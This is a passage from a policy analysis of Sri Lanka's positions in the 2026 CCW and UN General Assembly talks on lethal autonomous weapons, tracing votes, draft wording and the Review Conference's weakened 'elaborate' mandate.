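Several governments think none of this needs a new rule. Israel told the September session that existing IHL is sufficient for any weapon with autonomous capabilities, and that the text should state the result the law requires, not the process for reaching it. Türkiye and the United States said that human control is not a rule of customary law, the unwritten law formed by what states consistently do and accept as binding. A week later, in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia accepted that human control is important but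 wanted each state to decide its form.

Singapore objected that constant human control seemed to contradict the very notion of autonomy. It described an air-defence system facing threats that arrive within seconds, too fast for a person to intervene meaningfully. Sri Lanka had already argued in March that a person in a very fast attack might only "rubber stamp" the machine's choice, so control had to mean active oversight of specific attacks. That is a fair warning about attacks on people or vehicles, but it does not help a ship's crew facing an incoming missile. Sri Lanka proposed no exception for missile defence in either March or September.

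Opponents of a treaty also point to national weapons reviews under Article 36. In its most careful response, in 2020, Sri Lanka accepted that the article imposes a legal obligation but noted that it sets no method for the review. One government might test a drone for months while another might rely on the manufacturer's description, and neither has to publish the result. Sri Lanka named transparency and consistency as the main problems, and asked states with experience of such reviews to explain how they checked for human control.

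Sri Lanka (2026) mistakenly described the reviews as voluntary at the June 2026 discussions on military AI, contradicting its 2020 statement, but the earlier criticism is still valid. The obligation to conduct reviews also does not apply to every state. Türkiye, which is not a party to Additional Protocol I, told the September session that it would conduct reviews only in accordance with its own obligations.

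In June, Sri Lanka also made an argument about decision-support systems, which analyse data and recommend targets to people. These systems work faster than the people they advise. Sri Lanka said the choice of target can become a "pre-defined" result of how engineers designed the system, which makes it hard to say who is accountable. A weapons review could examine the design, but it takes place before anyone uses the system in a particular attack. The argument also weakens Sri Lanka's case for real-time supervision, because a supervisor who depends on such a system may be approving choices that engineers made years earlier.

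### What the adopted text kept

The group stopped the clock on the evening of Friday 4 September and finished early on Saturday, so its report is dated Friday. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) blamed Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening provisions that had wide support. In den Bosch described the result to the committee preparing the Review Conference. Together, the two accounts show how most of Sri Lanka's requests fared.

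| Sri Lanka's request | Result in September 2026 |
|---|---|
| A broad definition | Kept, based on what a system is capable of |
| Human judgement and control as a requirement | Kept, as "control and human judgment" |
| A ban on weapons designed to target people | Absent from the July draft and from both accounts of the final text |
| Predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable weapons | Terms cut; people must be able to understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects |
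| Ethical considerations | Cut |
| Rules for the whole life of a weapon | Some measures kept; references to design and development cut |
| International law beyond IHL | Narrowed to law applicable in armed conflict |

Sri Lanka also lost the paragraph against manufacturing and transferring weapons that cannot comply with IHL. The United Nations reported that in den Bosch removed it on 3 September because some delegations would not accept "shall" and a softer verb might have weakened existing obligations. In March Sri Lanka had opposed only the paragraph's exception for training and countermeasures. It now said it was "cautious" about losing the whole paragraph, and Austria and Brazil also regretted the deletion. Neither in den Bosch nor Human Rights Watch reported whether "as feasible" and "directly or indirectly" remained in the final version.

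Sri Lanka did not block the report over any of this. On 3 September it called the revised draft "a minimum standard to move to the next step" and held back some comments for the sake of consensus. Türkiye also joined the consensus but stated for the record that the group's work should not serve as a step towards a legally binding instrument.

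## General Assembly votes and the 2026 attempt to open negotiations

Sri Lanka accepted the expert group's weakened report in September 2026 as a step towards negotiations, which it hoped the Review Conference would open in November. The General Assembly had by then adopted three resolutions on autonomous weapons, and the First Committee approved a fourth in October. Large majorities voted for all four, but any one party to the CCW can block the opening of negotiations there.

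### Four votes in New York

The figures below are votes for, votes against and abstentions. The full Assembly normally votes on the committee's disarmament drafts in December, so the last row has only the committee's vote.

| Resolution | What the Assembly asked for | First Committee | Full Assembly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78/241 (2023) | A report on states' views by the Secretary-General | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 |
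| 79/62 (2024) | Informal consultations in New York in 2025 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 |
| 80/57 (2025) | Completion of the set of elements, with a view to negotiations | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 |
| Draft of October 2026 | Negotiations | 163–5–9 | |

The Assembly began cautiously with Resolution 78/241, which stressed an "urgent need" to address the concerns about these weapons, in particular through the expert group. The resolution asked the Secretary-General to collect the views of governments, the Red Cross, scientists and industry, and put the subject on the next year's agenda. It did not call for a treaty, and it recognised that new technologies could in some circumstances help protect civilians. By 2025 the Assembly was calling on the CCW's parties to finish the set of elements "with a view to future negotiations", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions,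 Decisions of Its First Committee*. Semblen's *UN Geneva talks on autonomous weapons rules*, a comparison of press coverage, describes the 2026 draft as a call for negotiations.

Sri Lanka voted for the 2023 resolution, according to the UN's roll call of 22 December. Support for the resolution fell from 164 votes in committee to 152 in the full Assembly, probably more because of absences than because states changed their positions, as 26 members did not vote in December. In 2025 the United Nations named all thirteen states that voted against or abstained in the full Assembly, and Sri Lanka was not one of them.

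States could vote for these texts without supporting a treaty. The United States supported the 2023 draft, but its delegate told the First Committee that "the time is not right" to negotiate a binding instrument and opposed any process parallel to the CCW, according to the UN General Assembly's *First Committee, 28th meeting* (2023). In 2025, when the text mentioned negotiations, the United States voted against it. Israel went from abstaining to voting against, and Argentina and Poland from voting in favour to abstaining. Still, more states voted in favour than in 2023.

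### India's vote

Sri Lanka voted for the 2023 resolution, as did Bangladesh, Bhutan, the Maldives, Nepal and Pakistan. India was the only country in the region to vote against it, joining Russia, Belarus and Mali.

India's comments on land mines at the committee's meeting of 1 November 2023 suggest one difference between India and Sri Lanka. India's delegate praised the CCW's protocol on mines for taking account of the "legitimate defence requirements of States, especially those with long borders". India supports the eventual elimination of anti-personnel mines but has not joined the treaty that bans them, while Sri Lanka has. If India values the CCW for leaving room for military needs, it has reason to be wary when the Assembly takes up a weapon the CCW is already discussing. India neither opposed the 2025 resolution nor abstained on it, so it either voted in favour or did not vote.

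Russia opposed the 2023 draft. Its delegate, Belousov, said the sponsors meant to move the subject out of the expert group, which he called "the only and best forum". He argued that autonomous weapons could make fewer errors than human operators, and that existing law applied to them fully and needed no updating. Iran, which abstained, objected that the draft did not define the weapons and that human rights did not belong in a disarmament text.

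### What "main sponsor" means

At the CCW's annual meeting on 16 November 2023, Sri Lanka described itself as "one of the main sponsors" of the resolution. It also said the Assembly had adopted the text, although only the First Committee had voted by then. Perera repeated the description in October 2025, and in 2026 the Permanent Mission of Sri Lanka called the country "a main sponsor of the UNGA Resolution".

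A country that sponsors a draft puts its name to it, which shows stronger support than voting for it. But dozens of states may sponsor the same text, and not all of them help write it or gather support. Colombia drew this distinction at the committee's 2023 meeting when it named itself, Germany and Cambodia as the sponsors of a resolution on mines and then invited all other states to co-sponsor it. Austria led the drafting of the text on autonomous weapons and introduced it in 2023. "Main sponsor" has no fixed meaning in the Assembly, so Sri Lanka can use the phrase for a supporting role, and the phrase is not evidence that Sri Lanka shaped the wording.

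Sri Lanka's diplomats have also made the resolution sound stronger than it was. Perera mentioned it in the same sentence as Sri Lanka's support for "the early commencement of negotiations", although the Assembly did not request negotiations in 2023.

### The requests for a stronger mandate

In Geneva, Sri Lanka asked for more than the Assembly had. At the same meeting in November 2023, it wanted the parties to renew the expert group "with a stronger mandate", and recalled that the UN Secretary-General had called for a treaty by 2026. It did not insist on immediate negotiations. It thanked the group's chair for balancing divergent views and hoped the parties would agree on his text by consensus.

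The group's new mandate was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", as quoted in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). When work under it began, the Permanent Mission of Sri Lanka called it "the most ambitious mandate since the establishment of the GGE". That was true, but the mandate only allowed governments to draft parts of a treaty, without committing them to make one.

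The parties' next two annual meetings did not change this, and the group's mandate ended in 2026, so the decision fell to the Review Conference.

Sri Lanka's requests became firmer as the conference approached. On 31 August the Permanent Mission of Sri Lanka (2026) told the expert group that the set of elements was "the single most viable pathway to initiate negotiations", and warned against watering it down. A week later Sumith Dassanayake, by then Sri Lanka's ambassador in Geneva, addressed the committee preparing the conference. He asked for an explicit, time-limited negotiating mandate and said the conference had to go beyond generic, exploratory programmes of work (Colombo Gazette, *Permanent Representative to the United Nations in Geneva, Sumith Dassanayake, calls for*, 2026).

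Sri Lanka spoke as an ordinary delegation this time. The parties had reserved the conference's presidency for a member of the Non-Aligned Movement, to which Sri Lanka belongs, but a United Nations transcript shows that the movement did not put forward a candidate. The Western group then nominated Julien Thöni of Switzerland. This looks like a missed opportunity for Sri Lanka, which likes to recall its 2015 presidency, and for the movement, most of whose members want a treaty, although a president cannot overrule an objection.

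Many other states shared Sri Lanka's position. By 4 September, Automated Decision Research, the monitoring arm of the Stop Killer Robots campaign, had counted 76 states that wanted negotiations based on the expert group's text. Seventy of them belonged to the CCW, a majority of its 128 parties. It also counted 130 states, including some outside the convention, that had at some time supported a binding treaty.

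### The opening of the Review Conference

The conference stalled on its first morning, 16 November. Russia blocked the agenda because it objected to letting observers, including the European Union and civil society groups, take the floor, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Its delegate had signalled this objection in September, when he complained to the preparatory committee that observers had used earlier meetings for "accusatory, politicized statements" against parties. Russia let that committee proceed on condition that doing so set no precedent.

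Thöni held informal consultations instead, and Sri Lanka first spoke at them on 17 November. The delegates were discussing a proposal by Thöni and Elmer Salcedo, the Peruvian ambassador who chaired the conference's committee on autonomous weapons. The proposal would have given the expert group two years to negotiate a legally binding protocol.

According to Semblen's summary of the coverage, the United States proposed a five-year mandate leading to a non-binding agreement, while Britain, France and Germany wanted negotiations that left open whether the result would be binding. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led a push for a treaty within one year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), a summary of the Guardian's reporting.

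Sri Lanka chose the two-year proposal. In *Remarks by H.E. Sumith Dassanayake, Ambassador and Permanent Representative of Sri Lanka*, Dassanayake (2026) gave it "broad support" and asked for "an explicit, time-bound mandate to negotiate a legally binding instrument". He wanted the protocol to prohibit weapons that operate outside human control, that target people directly or that do not comply with IHL. He said that after more than a decade of talks, and with a set of elements agreed, a mandate for more deliberation was "neither necessary nor productive". He also warned that the convention's relevance depended partly on dealing with new issues in time.

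Midway through the week, Stop Killer Robots reported that 98 states supported a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. Magnus Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, and some of his details come from conversations in the corridors. The press reports support the main points but give less detail about the drafts.

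By Thursday evening, 19 November, the main parts of the two-year proposal were in square brackets, which diplomats put around wording they have not agreed. The proposal now included "consider and formulate", the old mandate's wording, as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol". Delegations had also qualified the purpose of any resulting text, which would mainly clarify or codify existing law and add new rules only "where necessary". This favoured governments that considered existing law sufficient, because a protocol that only restated the law would add little to it.

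On Friday afternoon a new draft proposed negotiations on a "framework protocol". Løvold writes that nobody seemed to know what this was, or how it would fit into a convention that is already a framework. According to The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026), Reuters saw a draft that day in which states would "progressively develop further rules and other possible measures". Russia repeatedly objected and proposed small amendments, and Russian and American delegates gathered around Thöni as the 6 p.m. deadline approached.

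The talks continued through the night. Supporters of a treaty first gave up the word "framework", and then the guarantee of a protocol. The next version was for an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions, "with the presumption of a protocol", and the version after that left out that presumption.

At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the screen in the closed meeting showed a proposal to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". This wording would no longer have committed states to a treaty, but Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3.30 a.m. the text said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions. The conference adopted this version, and the talks ended just before 5 a.m.

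Russia's motive in the last hours is uncertain. Delegates told one another that the head of its delegation had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. That may have been true, or it may have been an excuse to hold out while others made concessions. Either would be consistent with Russia's position since at least 2023, when Belousov opposed both a binding instrument and a moratorium.

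The American role is harder to determine. Løvold blames both Russia and the United States in his headline, but in his account of the final hours only Russia objects to particular words. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weaker agreement to both. The United States had no need to block the word "negotiate" at 3 a.m. if Russia was already doing so, and its own proposal for a non-binding agreement shows that it did not want the original mandate either. Israel also opposed binding rules. According to Semblen's summary of a Politico report, two European diplomats named Britain, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye among the other states resisting them.

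### What the decision allows

The parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" on autonomous weapons over the next two years. They set a time limit, as Sri Lanka had asked, but did not decide whether the instrument would be binding or prohibit anything.

A mandate to "elaborate" a text can lead to a treaty. In 2019 the General Assembly, on Russia's own proposal, set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, which the Assembly adopted in 2024. That committee's mandate, however, specified a convention. Changing "protocol" to "instrument" and removing the reference to prohibitions weakened the Geneva mandate more than the word "elaborate" did. Delegates who want a treaty can still propose one under the new mandate, but those who do not can propose a declaration instead.

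The mandate goes further than the 2023 mandate, under which the group could formulate only "elements". Thöni called the outcome "a significant achievement", and Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the path to a binding instrument "is still open". Human Rights Watch's Verity Coyle called the outcome "disappointing", and the ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed on an immediate mandate to negotiate.

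These accounts of the decision can all be right. The parties could adopt a protocol in 2028, but only if Russia and the United States change their minds or decide not to object. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the decision simply as more talks until 2028.

### Whether to stay in the convention

Critics think the week settled whether to keep working in this forum. Løvold concludes that states serious about protecting people from these weapons will have to act elsewhere. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, said consensus had produced "an empty agreement" that would drag out discussions for years. These critics argue that governments with no interest in a treaty can easily delay it by objecting to an agenda, then a verb, then the draft, with each concession by the majority becoming the starting point for the next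 round.

The parties to the CCW adopted their last new ban, on blinding lasers, in 1995. They adopted Protocol V in 2003, but it restricts no weapon. Critics can slightly understate this record, as when Bot Mutiny repeats the Guardian's statement that the CCW has passed no new law regulating weapons in 30 years.

Sri Lanka has joined the treaties banning anti-personnel mines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons, all of which came about in the ways the critics recommend. It joined the nuclear ban in 2023, although no nuclear-armed state has done so. It therefore has no principled objection to a treaty without the main military powers.

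One argument for staying with the expert group is that those powers take part in it. In 2023 Russia told the First Committee that all the key states researching and using these weapons took part in the group, and the United States praised its military and technical expertise. Both had an interest in a forum where they could block a treaty, but they were right about the participants. Sri Lanka argued in 2016 that countries with less access to the technology were more likely to suffer from it. A treaty that only those countries joined would not restrict the armies that might use these weapons against them.

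A CCW protocol also binds only the states that accept it, so this matters less than it may seem. Russia could choose not to block a protocol in 2028 and then never join it. Requiring consensus can ensure that the military powers help write the rules, which may make those states more willing to comply. But it also lets them weaken the rules before adoption, as they did with the mandate.

A treaty outside the CCW, even one among willing states, could lose support if its members felt threatened. When the Assembly voted on the mine ban in 2025, the United Nations noted reports that several countries intended to withdraw from it.

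A breakaway process would also need a government to lead it and enough others to follow. The 163 states that voted for the 2026 draft did not vote to leave the CCW. In a joint statement that Brazil delivered in September, 47 countries asked for negotiations "within the CCW". At the end of the conference, Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, urged compromise because "we cannot leave the table with empty hands". Some of the 47 might lead or join a breakaway process after November, but they have not yet said so.

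In June 2026 Sri Lanka said that "complementarity" between the different discussions was essential, which suggests that it wanted the New York talks to support those in Geneva, not replace them. That position was reasonable while a negotiating mandate seemed possible, but it is harder to defend now unless Sri Lanka expects Russia to accept in two years what it refused in November. Sri Lanka could instead turn to the General Assembly, where a majority could convene a treaty conference. This would be consistent with Perera's 2025 call for early negotiations, which did not name a forum.

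On 26 November, five days after the conference ended, Sri Lanka's mission in Geneva published the remarks Dassanayake made on 17 November. He spoke before the outcome, so the remarks do not show whether Sri Lanka would support a treaty process elsewhere. He had told the other parties that a mandate for more deliberation would not be productive, but the mandate they adopted permits two more years of deliberation.
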